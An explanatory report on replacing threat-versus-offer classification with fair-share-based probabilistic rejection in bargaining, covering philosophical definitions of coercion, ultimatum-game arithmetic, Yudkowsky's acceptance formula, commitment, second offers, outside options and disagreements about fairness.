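# Using fair shares and probabilistic rejection instead of identifying threats

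## Why look for a substitute for deciding what is a threat?

Proportional rejection is a rule for answering take-it-or-leave-it proposals. An agent that follows it rejects a proposal more often the further the proposal is from a fair division of the gains. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The rule comes from decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, and is meant to replace the much simpler-sounding policy of refusing threats and accepting offers.

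Most people hold some version of the simpler policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion pays, mentions the United States' public policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a kidnapper who expects no ransom has little reason to kidnap. But an agent with this policy also wants to buy groceries and sign contracts, so the policy has to allow ordinary commerce. The agent therefore needs a classifier, a procedure that sorts each proposal as either a threat or ordinary commerce before the agent decides how to respond.

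The demander makes a proposal, and the responder accepts or rejects it. The responder cannot tell threats from offers by their wording. Scott Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, reduces a conditional threat to a schema in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does some act, and observes that every ordinary offer fits the same schema. "Your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley, but a drug company selling a life-saving product could present a patient with the same choice.

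Payoffs do not settle what counts as a threat either. Economists and decision theorists describe payoffs in terms of utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so the numbers alone don't determine the point below which an outcome counts as harm. In simple examples, money can stand in for utility. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) describes a town with one used car for sale and one interested buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between leaves them $3,000 better off in total than no sale. This joint gain is called the surplus. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the cash, and this pair of outcomes is called the disagreement point. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 leaves the seller a tenth of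 the surplus.

In a case from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If there is no deal and she presses it, Alice ends with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob $9,000. Measured from that disagreement point, the deal creates a surplus of $10,500 and Bob receives six-sevenths of it, which makes Alice look far more generous than the car buyer. Nobody would call her generous, because without her demand Bob would have kept his $10,000 and there would have been nothing to negotiate. The essay points out that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have the same payoff structure. To tell them apart, the responder also needs a course of events to compare the proposal with, which philosophers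 call the baseline.

### Definitions that use a baseline

The modern discussion starts from "Coercion", a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. For Nozick, a threat would leave its target worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would leave the target better off. To apply the test, one compares this baseline with the outcome of the proposal that the target likes less. Anderson gives two easy examples. A passer-by who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, so the armed robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who declines to pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel salesman is making an offer.

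"Expected", however, can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Kiener, in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, calls these the statistical baseline and the moral baseline. They agree in a robbery, but Nozick built a case in which they differ. An owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says that there will be no beating tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task. The same proposal, with the same payoffs, is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave stands to gain, and a threat relative to the moral baseline, under which nobody beats or owns him.

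Nozick also discusses a rescuer who names a price for saving a drowning man. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), the rescuer is making a threat if people routinely save the drowning and an offer if they routinely let them drown. A later handout from the same course, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), sets the price at $10,000 and applies three tests from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. The proposal is an offer under the statistical test, since the man would otherwise die, but a threat under the moral test if the rescuer had a duty to help for free. The phenomenological test depends only on how the recipient sees the proposal.

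Where the normal and moral baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral course of events, with no beatings, so the owner has made a threat. A drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20, and now insists that the addict also perform some disagreeable task, has made a threat too, because the addict prefers the usual arrangement to the moral one, in which the dealer supplies nothing. This solution is awkward for an agent that refuses threats, because the baseline it prefers will tend to be the one that makes the proposal look worse. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted preference to decide every case. Anderson replied that employees would prefer wages without work and households would prefer free electricity, so dismissal for shirking and disconnection for non-payment would both become coercive threats. Even a baseline of what the demander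 normally does, with no appeal to preference, gives the wrong result in ordinary markets. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, credits Harry Frankfurt with observing that it makes a simple price rise a threat, even when the customer can go to another shop.

Wertheimer's test is openly moral. In his 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, a proposal is a threat if the demander would make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which he often took to mean violating the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer accepted that other baselines are useful for other purposes, but he thought questions about wrongdoing and responsibility call for a moral one. His account handles the slave case well but has more trouble with the drowning man. Throwing a person overboard violates her rights, but Anderson's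 *Notes to Coercion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether refusing her an easy rescue does too. If it does not, the rescuer can demand an exorbitant price without making a threat.

Six years before Wertheimer's book, Zimmerman raised a more general objection against Nozick. He was discussing the old dispute over whether employers coerce workers whose only alternative to a bad job is starvation. If the answer depends on whether capitalist employment is just, people have to settle that first, and asking about coercion then adds nothing: "The only real issue would already have been decided." The objection also applies, perhaps with more force, to a responder who wants a classifier in order to decide whether to pay. If the classifier uses a moral baseline, the responder must first work out who owes what to whom, which is often exactly what the two parties are arguing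 about.

Zimmerman's own baseline, which avoids moral premises, is the situation the recipient would be in without special interference by the demander. If an employer offers very low pay to someone stranded on an island, the offer is coercive if the employer has been preventing the islanders from building boats, but not if the employer merely turned up. These verdicts are sensible, but to reach them the responder has to know how it came to be stranded, and a demander who stopped the boats has a reason to hide that.

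### Definitions that use the demander's purpose

A second family of definitions depends on the demander's plans. Under the strategic definition, a threat is an action that someone plans only because of the response they expect. Suppose a landowner intends to build a wall that will block a neighbour's view, and asks for money not to build it. If the landowner wants the wall anyway, for privacy, the proposal is an offer, because the money is compensation for giving up the wall. The proposal is a threat if the landowner has no use for a wall and thought of it only as a way to get paid, even though the neighbour's payoffs are the same in both cases.

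Nozick used a similar idea to separate threats from warnings. The handout *Coercion* gives examples in which an employer announces that the business will close if the staff vote for a union. An employer who would rather stay open, or does not care either way, and who makes the announcement to sway the vote, is threatening the staff. An employer who would prefer to close, and who makes the announcement only to inform the staff, is warning them. People disagree about the case in between, where the employer would close in any event but makes the announcement because it will put people off the union.

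The strategic definition is attractive to an agent choosing a policy because it picks out the actions that a policy of refusal can prevent. A landowner who would build only for the money drops the plan once it is clear that none will come. But a landowner who wants privacy builds anyway, so a neighbour who refuses to pay loses the view and gains nothing by refusing.

But the definition depends on a fact about the demander that the responder usually cannot observe and that the demander has an interest in misrepresenting. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* gives familiar examples from diplomacy, such as the negotiator who is personally happy with the terms but cannot promise to control the army once it arrives, or the one who pleads for a concession because the president is crazy. Both try to present a harm as something that would happen anyway. The slave-owner, by contrast, really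 would have carried out the beating without expecting anything in return, so the strategic definition counts his proposal as an offer, a verdict that most readers of Nozick find intolerable.

Ordinary bargaining causes the opposite problem. A car seller who walks away from an offer of $5,300 gives up a gain of $300 only in the hope that the buyer will come back with more, so he is acting for the sake of the response. *Extortion and trade negotiations* accepts that this makes walking away a threat, and describes trade talks as a series of such threats by both sides. To isolate extortion, it adds further conditions. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the demander, but worse for the victim than the default, which is what happens if the demander makes no threat. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the demander than both backing down and the default. It must also be worse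 for the victim than the default. A failed car sale leaves the buyer where he started, so under the last condition the stubborn seller is not extorting him.

These conditions are precise, but they still depend on a baseline, because they are comparisons with a default, and people often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was that there were no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet Union's was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut pay, the union's default is the company's long-standing practice of paying decent wages, while the management's is a company that makes a profit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default as what an agent would do if it were only maximising its own utility, but also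 gives an example where this definition has an awkward result. A purely selfish person would by default walk past a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes people for failing to help is technically extortion, even though it makes most people better off.

The distinction between threats and offers is still useful. Anderson is right that people usually know what is normal and can easily tell a threat from an offer. The hard cases arise when the parties disagree about what is normal or about what one owes the other. A demander who knows that the responder refuses threats has a motive to make an easy case hard.

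### What a wrong classification costs

A responder can mistake an extortionist for a trader and pay. Bob would immediately lose the $1,000 demanded, but he may lose more later, because Alice and everyone else who hears of it would learn that he pays. Ten such demands would cost him as much as the button. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as the main practical difference between extortion and trade, because a reputation for giving in encourages people to prepare harms, while a reputation for closing deals encourages them to offer things worth buying.

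The opposite mistake is to treat an honest trader as an extortionist and refuse the deal. Both parties then lose the surplus they would have shared, $3,000 in the car example, and they may lose future deals too. The harm is greater if the responder also punishes those it takes for extortionists, as a target with a strong deterrence policy might. The trader would see the punishment as an unprovoked attack and may well retaliate.

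Making the classifier more suspicious means it misses fewer threats but mistakes more legitimate proposals for threats. If the responder refuses everything classified as a threat and accepts everything else, a small change in how a proposal looks can decide whether it is accepted, which is why negotiators put so much work into shifting the default.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, removes the argument over baselines and keeps the rest of the problem. An experimenter puts up $10 for two people to divide in a single round. The demander proposes a split. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed amount, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The rules set the disagreement point at zero for each player, and neither had any of the money beforehand, so the responder only has to decide the smallest share to accept. Yudkowsky treats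 the game as a model of bargaining wherever no competitive market fixes the price. The car buyer who insists on $5,300 is in effect a demander who keeps $9 and leaves the seller $1.

The classical analysis works backwards from the last move. A rational responder accepts $1, or any other positive amount, because the alternative is nothing. The demander foresees this, so it proposes $9 for itself and $1 for the responder, or $9.99 and a cent if the rules allow it. This is the answer under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, in which an agent compares the future effects of each available act. A responder who reasons this way can never discourage a greedy demand, because the demand has already been made by the time the responder chooses.

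The obvious remedy is a fixed threshold. The responder commits in advance to refusing anything below $5, even when that means losing $4. A demander who knows this asks for $5, because asking for more would get it nothing. The threshold works well as a deterrent, and the responder never has to decide whether a low proposal is a threat.

A fixed threshold has two faults. First, it need not be set at one half. A responder known to refuse everything below $9 will get $9 from a demander who follows the classical analysis, so a policy that protects against greed can be used just as well by a greedy responder. Second, it fails when both parties mean well. In Yudkowsky's example, the responder thinks $5 is fair and the demander sincerely thinks $4.99 is, so both leave with nothing. Or suppose that the car buyer proposes $6,500, halfway between the two valuations, and the seller considers $6,510 fair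 because the tyres are new. They lose a joint gain of $3,000 over a difference of $10. The same happens in every honest disagreement in which the demander's estimate of the responder's share is lower than the responder's own, however small the gap. Allowing a margin of tolerance and accepting $4.50, say, does not help, since a demander who can predict the responder will then propose $4.50.

Yudkowsky suggested informally, without deriving the idea from first principles, that the responder measure how unfair a proposal is instead of deciding whether it is a threat. The responder estimates the fair split and accepts any proposal that gives it at least its fair share. It refuses worse proposals with a probability that rises with the excess demanded, set just high enough that the demander gains slightly less on average by demanding more. A demander who asks in good faith for a cent too much then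 very rarely loses the deal, but one who asks for nearly everything loses it so often that asking for the fair share would have gained more on average. The responder still needs a reference point for measuring unfairness.

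## How does rejecting some unfair demands remove the gain from making them?

Suppose that the responder has settled on a reference point and knows what the fair deal would be worth to the demander. Simple arithmetic then shows how often it must reject an unfair demand. The calculation uses three payoffs, all of them the demander's:

- F, what the demander gets from the fair deal
- U, what it gets if the responder accepts its unfair demand
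- D, what it gets if the responder rejects the demand

U is larger than F, or the demander would have no reason to ask for more than its fair share. F is larger than D, or it would have no reason to want the fair deal. If the responder accepts with probability p, the demander gets U with probability p and D otherwise, so its average payoff is pU + (1 − p)D. The unfair demand loses out to the fair one when this average is below F, which happens when

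p < (F − D)/(U − D)

The fraction on the right, which this report calls the ceiling, is the demander's gain from the fair deal divided by its gain from getting its way, both compared with no deal. If the fair deal would give the demander three-quarters of the gain it asks for, the responder accepts slightly less than three-quarters of the time.

The formula does not include the responder's own payoffs, although they usually affect what is fair. It also does not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the demander's utility, because subtraction removes the zero and division removes the unit.

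In Yudkowsky's serial novel *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, children learn the rule by dividing 12 "jellychips", where a fair split is six each. When one child proposes to keep seven and leave five, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7 (about 86%), so the proposer gets slightly less than six chips on average. When the first child proposes to keep eight, the second accepts with a probability below 6/8 (75%) by a slightly larger margin, so asking for eight yields less on average than asking for seven. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online essay about using the rule at work, quotes a passage from the novel in which the teachers stress that the children are not retaliating. An unfair proposal may be an honest mistake, and the proposer still gets nearly as much on average as a fair proposal would have brought.

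In the $10 ultimatum game with a fair split of $5 each, an offer of $4 leaves the demander with $6, so the ceiling on the probability of acceptance is 5/6. At a probability slightly below that, the demander averages just under $5 and the responder about $3.33. If the offer is $1, the ceiling is 5/9, and the demander again averages just under $5, but the responder averages only about 56 cents. The table compares these figures with a policy of accepting with probability equal to the share offered.

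| Offer | Proportional rejection: accepts just under | Demander averages just under | Responder averages about | Probability equal to share: accepts | Demander averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepts | exactly $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | 40% | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | 30% | $2.10 | $0.90 |
| $2 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | 20% | $1.60 | $0.40 |
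| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | 10% | $0.90 | $0.10 |

If the responder accepts each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, $5 is also the demander's best offer, but the responder rejects half of all fair offers. Always accepting $5 or more would fix this. The responder would still reject a $4 offer 60% of the time, though, when rejecting it 17% of the time is enough to make it worth less to the demander than offering $5.

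A responder earns less if it chooses its acceptance probabilities to get more than a fair share. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should not accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, which would push the demander to offer more than half. The demander's best reply is to offer two-thirds of the money, but the responder then accepts only four times in nine and averages $2.96, compared with the $5 it could have had by being fair.

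Against a demander who knows the policy and cares only about money, a fixed threshold of $5 works exactly as well as proportional rejection, because that demander offers $5 under either policy. Another commenter on the essay correctly objected that proportional rejection cannot get more out of a rational demander than a threshold can, and may tempt an over-optimistic one to make an unfair demand. Proportional rejection helps only when an unfair demand arrives anyway, which is common because people honestly misjudge what is fair. For example, a car buyer might offer $6,500 to a seller who thinks $6,510 is fair. The seller's price would leave the buyer a gain of $1,490, and the buyer is asking for $1,500, so the seller can accept almost 149 times in 150. A buyer who insists on $5,300 is asking for a gain of $2,700, so this seller will refuse about 45% of the time.

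The same formula works in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver who swerves loses 1 while the other gains 5, and both lose 100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair and would give each driver 2 on average. If one driver instead makes clear that it will go straight, then U is 5, F is 2 and D is −100. The ceiling is 102/105, or about 97%. If the responder swerves 97% of the time, the demander gets 1.85 on average, slightly less than from the coin toss, because the 3% chance of a crash cancels what it gains when the responder swerves. The responder loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if it never gave way.

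### How the lottery entered the rule

The American economist Thomas Schelling had already described the general use of such lotteries in *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959). In a game of pure conflict, players randomise so that the opponent cannot predict them. Schelling pointed out that in games that mix conflict with common interest, a player often cares more that the other side predicts its behaviour correctly. Randomising in such games has mainly served to divide things that cannot be cut up. A rejection is indivisible in this sense, because the responder cannot reject one-sixth of a deal. It can instead reject the whole deal one time in six, and it wants the demander to know that it will.

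Economists also knew the inequality well before the online discussions. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer makes either a fair offer, worth 2 to each player, or a low one, worth 3 to the proposer and 1 to the responder. A refusal leaves both with nothing. Fair offers are an equilibrium only if responders accept low ones at most two-thirds of the time, which is the ceiling the inequality gives when F is 2, U is 3 and D is 0. Gale and colleagues were describing where a population of players might settle, and did not recommend the figure as a policy.

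Online, the idea grew out of Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The post allowed an agent to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ended up with less than its fair share. It used a series of steadily worse settlements, and a reader suggested a lottery instead in the comments. In the example under discussion, two programs earn 12 each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they don't. One of them wants a deal that gives it 13 and the other 11. If the other accepts 80% of the time, the demander averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the fair deal, and the responder averages 10.4. A second reader called this policy exploitable because the responder does worse than under the fair deal and the demander does not. The reply was that the demander has nothing to gain either, and that the responder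 could always add a margin by leaving it "a little less".

Yudkowsky turned the suggestion into an explicit curve in 2016. For an offer of q dollars out of $10, with q below 5, the responder accepts with probability

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, this is exactly the ceiling. The exponent of 1.01 lowers it slightly, and by more for more extreme demands. Yudkowsky rounds the result for a $4 offer to 83%, which gives the demander an average of $4.98 and the responder $3.32. For a $1 offer, the demander's average falls to about $4.97. According to the page, a similar analysis may well exist in the large literature on the ultimatum game. The two-thirds condition of Gale and colleagues comes close to one.

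In 2018 a post on the forum LessWrong applied the lottery to two business partners who each believe they did most of the work. The post distinguished fairness based on the partners' opinions about who deserves what from fairness that consists in not letting anyone profit from a biased opinion. Most readers meet the rule in the form that *Project Lawful* later gave it. By 2024 forum members were applying it to Chicken, ultimatums and threats in general, reasoning that an agent can give in to a threat most of the time without making it worthwhile to threaten.

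### Why the margin is needed

If the responder accepts at exactly the ceiling, an unfair demand and a fair one bring the demander the same average payoff, so a self-interested demander has no reason to prefer either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other party. A pirate would demand the whole $10 from this responder. The responder would accept half the time, so the pirate would still average $5 and the responder would get nothing. Such agents may be rare, but a little spite or a small estimation error has the same effect when the payoffs are tied.

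The model Gale and colleagues used shows a similar fragility in a population that learns by trial and error. Proposers and responders gradually switch to whichever strategy has been earning more. If everyone makes fair offers and fewer than two-thirds of responders would accept a low one, a small disturbance leaves the population near where it started. This is no longer true at exactly two-thirds, because some responders learn from a few stray low offers that accepting earns more than refusing. The proportion who accept then rises past two-thirds, and low offers become profitable.

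A margin against pirates can be tiny. With Yudkowsky's exponent, the responder gives up less than a cent on average when offered $4. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes unexploitable bargaining, uses a larger margin in one example. Each player thinks it should get 1.1 units of utility and the other player 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists on reducing the other player's 0.8 by 0.1, so the other player's single best option is to agree to the 1.1.

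The margin must be larger if the demander cannot tell which responder it is facing. Yudkowsky considers a population in which most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, giving the demander an average of $4.90, while some "doves" accept it 90% of the time, giving $6.30. Offering $3 is worthwhile if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. Under the curve with the 1.01 exponent, about one dove in 80 responders would be enough. A responder who lives among doves therefore has a reason to reject more often than the formula alone requires, but it then loses more deals with demanders who were merely mistaken.

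### Whether the responder would really reject

A responder whose lottery comes up "reject" after a $4 offer gives up $4, which is irrational on the classical analysis. That analysis requires subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must be the best available at every point in the game, including points the strategy was meant to prevent. Proportional rejection fails this test because the only subgame-perfect plan for a responder is to accept any offer of at least a cent. It does form a Nash equilibrium with a fair demand, which means that neither party could do better by changing its strategy alone, because a responder who meets only fair demands never has to reject anything.

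The lottery makes the difficulty slightly worse. A person is normally content to let dice decide only if both results are equally good, and the responder would always prefer to accept. The lottery also makes cheating harder to detect, because nobody can infer from a single rejection whether the probability of acceptance was 83%, 10% or zero.

Strategists have long dealt with the first problem by constraining their own behaviour. Schelling (1980) calls this a strategic move, which influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects the strategist to do. For instance, a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect the people it would punish. Schelling repeats an unofficial report from the Korean War that when the US Treasury froze Communist Chinese assets, it knowingly froze some belonging to non-Communists too, so that nobody could extort money from the owners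 by threatening their relatives in China. The protection has limits, since a blackmailer can sometimes offer to pay the victim's fine.

Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on deterrence, *National Security Strategy*, list three ways to make such commitments credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Slantchev also argues that a threat can be credible even if it hurts the opponent no more than it hurts the one who carries it out. A responder could use the first method by handing the decision to a machine that runs the lottery and does not respond to appeals. A responder who bargains often could use the second, because a record of rejecting unfair demands helps in later negotiations.

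Decision theorists who favour proportional rejection want to do without such devices. They answer the classical objection by arguing that a rational agent should choose a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and then act on it. Under updateless decision theory, an agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and follows it even if a later observation makes a different act look better. Yudkowsky applies this to a demander who can predict the responder by simulating it or proving things about it. Such a demander bases its offer partly on how the responder would answer each possible offer. The responder's disposition to reject $1 is then part of why the demander offers $5, and an updateless responder counts that benefit even after it has been offered $1. Neither causal decision theory nor its main academic rival, evidential decision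 theory, allows this. An evidential agent considers what its choice would be evidence for, and once it has seen the $1 offer, rejecting it can no longer be evidence of a higher one.

Proportional rejection can earn a responder more than accepting every offer, even if few demanders predict well. Suppose some demanders correctly predict the responder's policy and offer $5 if it is proportional rejection, but $1 if it is to accept anything. The rest always offer $1. A responder who always accepts gets $1 from everyone. One who uses proportional rejection gets $5 from each demander in the first group and an average of about 56 cents from each in the second, so this responder earns more overall if more than a tenth of demanders are in the first group.

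But the argument does not single out $5 as the responder's threshold. As Yudkowsky observes, it favours a greedy threshold of $9 against a demander who follows causal decision theory. If both parties are updateless, each might try to be the one whose policy the other adapts to. The idea of a fair share stops this escalation, because a demander can use the same rule in reverse against a responder who accepts only $9 or more, offering the $9 with a probability below 5/9. If the demander offers $9 half the time and otherwise offers $1, which this responder rejects, the responder averages $4.50. So updateless reasoning explains how a responder could rationally stand by its rejections, but it takes the fair share as given.

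Computer programs can make their policies credible more directly, by letting others read them. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that see each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. They used a branch of logic about what can be proved to build programs that cooperate with each other without being identical copies, and that never cooperate with a program that defects. Classical theory predicts that both players defect in a single round, so this shows that a costly conditional policy can work without reputation or repetition. However, players in the dilemma don't bargain over shares, and the result does not show that two such programs would settle on proportional rejection.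 Transparency does offer the rule a way around the problem with the dice, because a demander who can read the code can see the acceptance probability.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a curve that its author, who led a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, gave the boss before an annual review. The curve gave the probability that the author would stay as 100% after the highest possible rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put the author on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll, because an employee who rolls badly may want to look for another job before giving notice. The author had offered to fix the random number cryptographically in advance so that the boss could check it later, but the company did not think this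 necessary. As one commenter warned, most workplaces would probably see such a document as a nasty trick, and the author would lose more in trust than the curve could gain.

A sloping published curve creates the right incentives only if it is strict enough. By the formula, a 10% chance that the employee leaves deters the company from giving an unfairly average rating only if that rating saves the company less than a tenth of what it gains by keeping the employee at that rating. A large company might easily save less than that on one raise, in which case the curve would be strict enough.

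The classical objection also assumes that people reason their way to their strategies. Gale and colleagues argue that most people learn them by trial and error. A willingness to reject low offers can then survive for a long time, because proposers learn not to make such offers and responders rarely have to act on it. They simulated a large population dividing a pie of 40 units, with a small rate of error on both sides. If responders' errors were not too rare compared with proposers', enough responders kept rejecting low offers to make those offers unprofitable. When responders made far fewer errors than proposers, offers fell to the minimum of 1 unit. Even when rejection persisted, the typical offer was only 7 to 9 units, or about a fifth of the pie, rather than an equal share.

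### Second offers

The rule so far assumes that a rejection ends the negotiation. In most real negotiations the demander can make another proposal, which makes unfair demands profitable again under the rule as stated. Suppose a demander asks for $9 of the $10, which the responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time, and settles for a fair $5 whenever the responder rejects. The demander then averages 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22, and the responder averages about $2.78.

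A patient demander can do better by lowering its demand one step at a time. In the 12-chip game, it could ask for 11 chips, then 10, and so on down to the fair 6, with the responder running a new lottery for each proposal. The two are then certain to reach a deal, and the demander averages nearly 10.3 chips. The responder can prevent this by refusing all further unfair proposals after the first rejection, but that doesn't stop a demander from dropping straight from $9 to $5.

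The mistake in both cases is using the wrong D. If the demander can expect something after a rejection, D has to include it. When a fair deal always follows without any loss, D equals F, so the formula's numerator and the ceiling are both zero. Any chance of acceptance would make the $9 demand worth trying, so p must fall to 0. The responder loses nothing as long as the fair deal does follow, because it can reject with certainty and collect its $5 a little later.

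Delay usually makes a deal less valuable. If the later deal is worth 80% of the original, each party gets $4 from a fair settlement in the second round, so D is 4 and the ceiling on the probability of accepting a $9 demand is (5 − 4)/(9 − 4), or 0.2. For a $6 demand it is 0.5, compared with 0.83 when there is only one round. The responder has to reject more often but loses less from each rejection. Facing the $9 demand, it averages $3.40 with a second round, compared with 56 cents in the single-round game.

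The responder can't easily know whether a second offer will come. If it estimates a one-half chance of an immediate fair offer, D is $2.50 and it can accept a $9 demand with a probability of at most about 38%. But the demander decides whether to make a second offer, and it has an incentive to describe its opening demand as final.

A responder can try to remove this choice from the demander by announcing that it will leave for good if the lottery goes against the demander. That restores the original D and the original formula. But people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer. A buyer may have tried another seller and found the price higher than expected, or the two sides may have learned something new about the goods. Refusing to deal with them then loses a deal that would benefit both sides, but making exceptions encourages every demander to claim new information. The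 responder could instead reject every early proposal outright, haggle as usual, and use the lottery only for the other side's final offer, but this works only if it can recognise that offer when it comes.

### Outside options and unknown payoffs

A demander that does not come back may go elsewhere. A clarification that Yudkowsky added to the 2013 post warns that a penalty has to take the other party's alternatives into account. If a seller of paperclips responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half the quantity, the buyer can get the same treatment from a second seller and end up with all the paperclips it wanted at that price. Probabilistic rejection has the same weakness. Suppose every responder in a large town accepts $1 of $10 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, and a demander loses nothing by trying another responder. The demander will sooner or later find one who accepts, so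 any single rejection does it no harm. Its D is higher than F, and no single responder can deter it, however likely that responder is to reject.

The formula still applies when the alternative is more modest. If the demander could get $4 elsewhere, D is 4. If its fair share is still $5, the ceiling for a $9 demand is again 0.2. But the alternative may also change the fair share. The two parties now gain only $6 by agreeing, and if an equal split of that gain is fair, the demander's fair share is $7 and the ceiling rises to 0.6. The same outside option can therefore require much more rejection or slightly less, depending on what the responder considers fair.

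Errors about the demander's payoffs can also make the rule too lenient. In the Chicken example, a responder that swerves 97% of the time is relying on the crash being very bad for the other driver. If the other driver would lose only 1 in a crash, the correct ceiling is 50%, and at 97% the demander averages about 4.8 instead of the fair 2. With F and U held fixed, a lower D always raises the ceiling, so a demander gains by exaggerating how bad a failure to agree would be for it, whereas hagglers usually pretend not to care.

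Calculating the ceiling from dollars can also give the wrong answer, because the formula uses utility. For a $4 offer, the dollar calculation gives 83%. If the demander is cautious and its utility grows with the square root of its winnings, the ceiling is 91%, so 83% is stricter than necessary. If the demander enjoys gambling and its utility grows with the square of its winnings, the ceiling is 69%, so 83% is too high to deter it.

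A responder who can narrow the demander's possible payoffs to a range can calculate the highest safe acceptance probability for each case and stay below the lowest of these, though it will then reject many demands more often than necessary. If it knows nothing about the demander's payoffs, it cannot be sure that any acceptance probability above zero is safe, and the rule's advocates usually advise rejecting the unfair demand outright.

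## What happens when both sides are sincere but disagree about fairness?

The acceptance formula uses only the responder's idea of a fair share. A sincere demander has its own idea, and may be just as unwilling to reward exaggeration. When two such parties meet, each thinks the other is asking for too much, and each will give up part of the surplus rather than reward what it sees as exaggeration.

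Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is about the two programs from the earlier lottery example, here called A and B, which can read each other's code. Over four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they earn (12, 12), with A's payoff first, if they always cooperate, and (8, 8), the disagreement point, if they always defect. A program that defects while the other cooperates gets 5 in that round, and the other gets nothing. If A always cooperates and B defects once, they earn (9, 14). Both (12, 12) and (9, 14) are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can gain unless another loses. If A accepts anything better than 8, B will read this in A's code and offer it only 9.

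Yudkowsky therefore assumes that A has a "magical" solution N, which picks out the fair outcome, here (12, 12). He doesn't explain in the post how to find N. The zero and unit of each program's utility are arbitrary, so equal numbers don't necessarily mean equal shares. Yudkowsky hoped that working out how an agent should use N would give some idea of what N should be.

N tells A which unfair bargains are safe to accept, namely those that also leave the other party with less than its fair share. Suppose B sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. If A accepts, B gets 13 instead of 12 because of what it believes, so other programs have a reason to adopt the same belief or fake it. A can safely accept (10, 11), even though this is worse for both programs. B then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with A, so nobody gains by copying B. The deal is safe for B too, because B thinks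 A deserved 11 and A got only 10. Both still do better than (8, 8). (The figures are illustrative. In the four-round game, a deal that leaves A with 11 can give B at most about 12.7, but the argument works for anything above 12.)

To reach such a deal, each program prepares a list of settlements that starts with its idea of the fair outcome and gets worse for both parties at every step. Yudkowsky's example starts with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number goes to the program that made the list. That program loses more than the other at each step. Unless one program has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet somewhere in the middle. If the terms become too lopsided, a program can end its list well before the disagreement point and fall back on no deal.

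### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

In the comments, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each party gets what the other thinks it deserves. A gets the 11 that B considers fair for A, and B gets the 12 that A considers fair for B. The result, (11, 12), is better for both than (10, 11), and neither could get more without exceeding what the other thinks fair. Neither party gains by exaggerating, because its view of fairness affects only the other party's payoff.

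The programs could average (11, 12) with a shared lottery that picks A's preferred deal with probability 3/8, B's preferred deal with probability 1/2 and no deal with probability 1/8. A's one-sided lottery in the previous section averaged (10.4, 12), so Armstrong's rule raises A's average by 0.6 and leaves B's unchanged.

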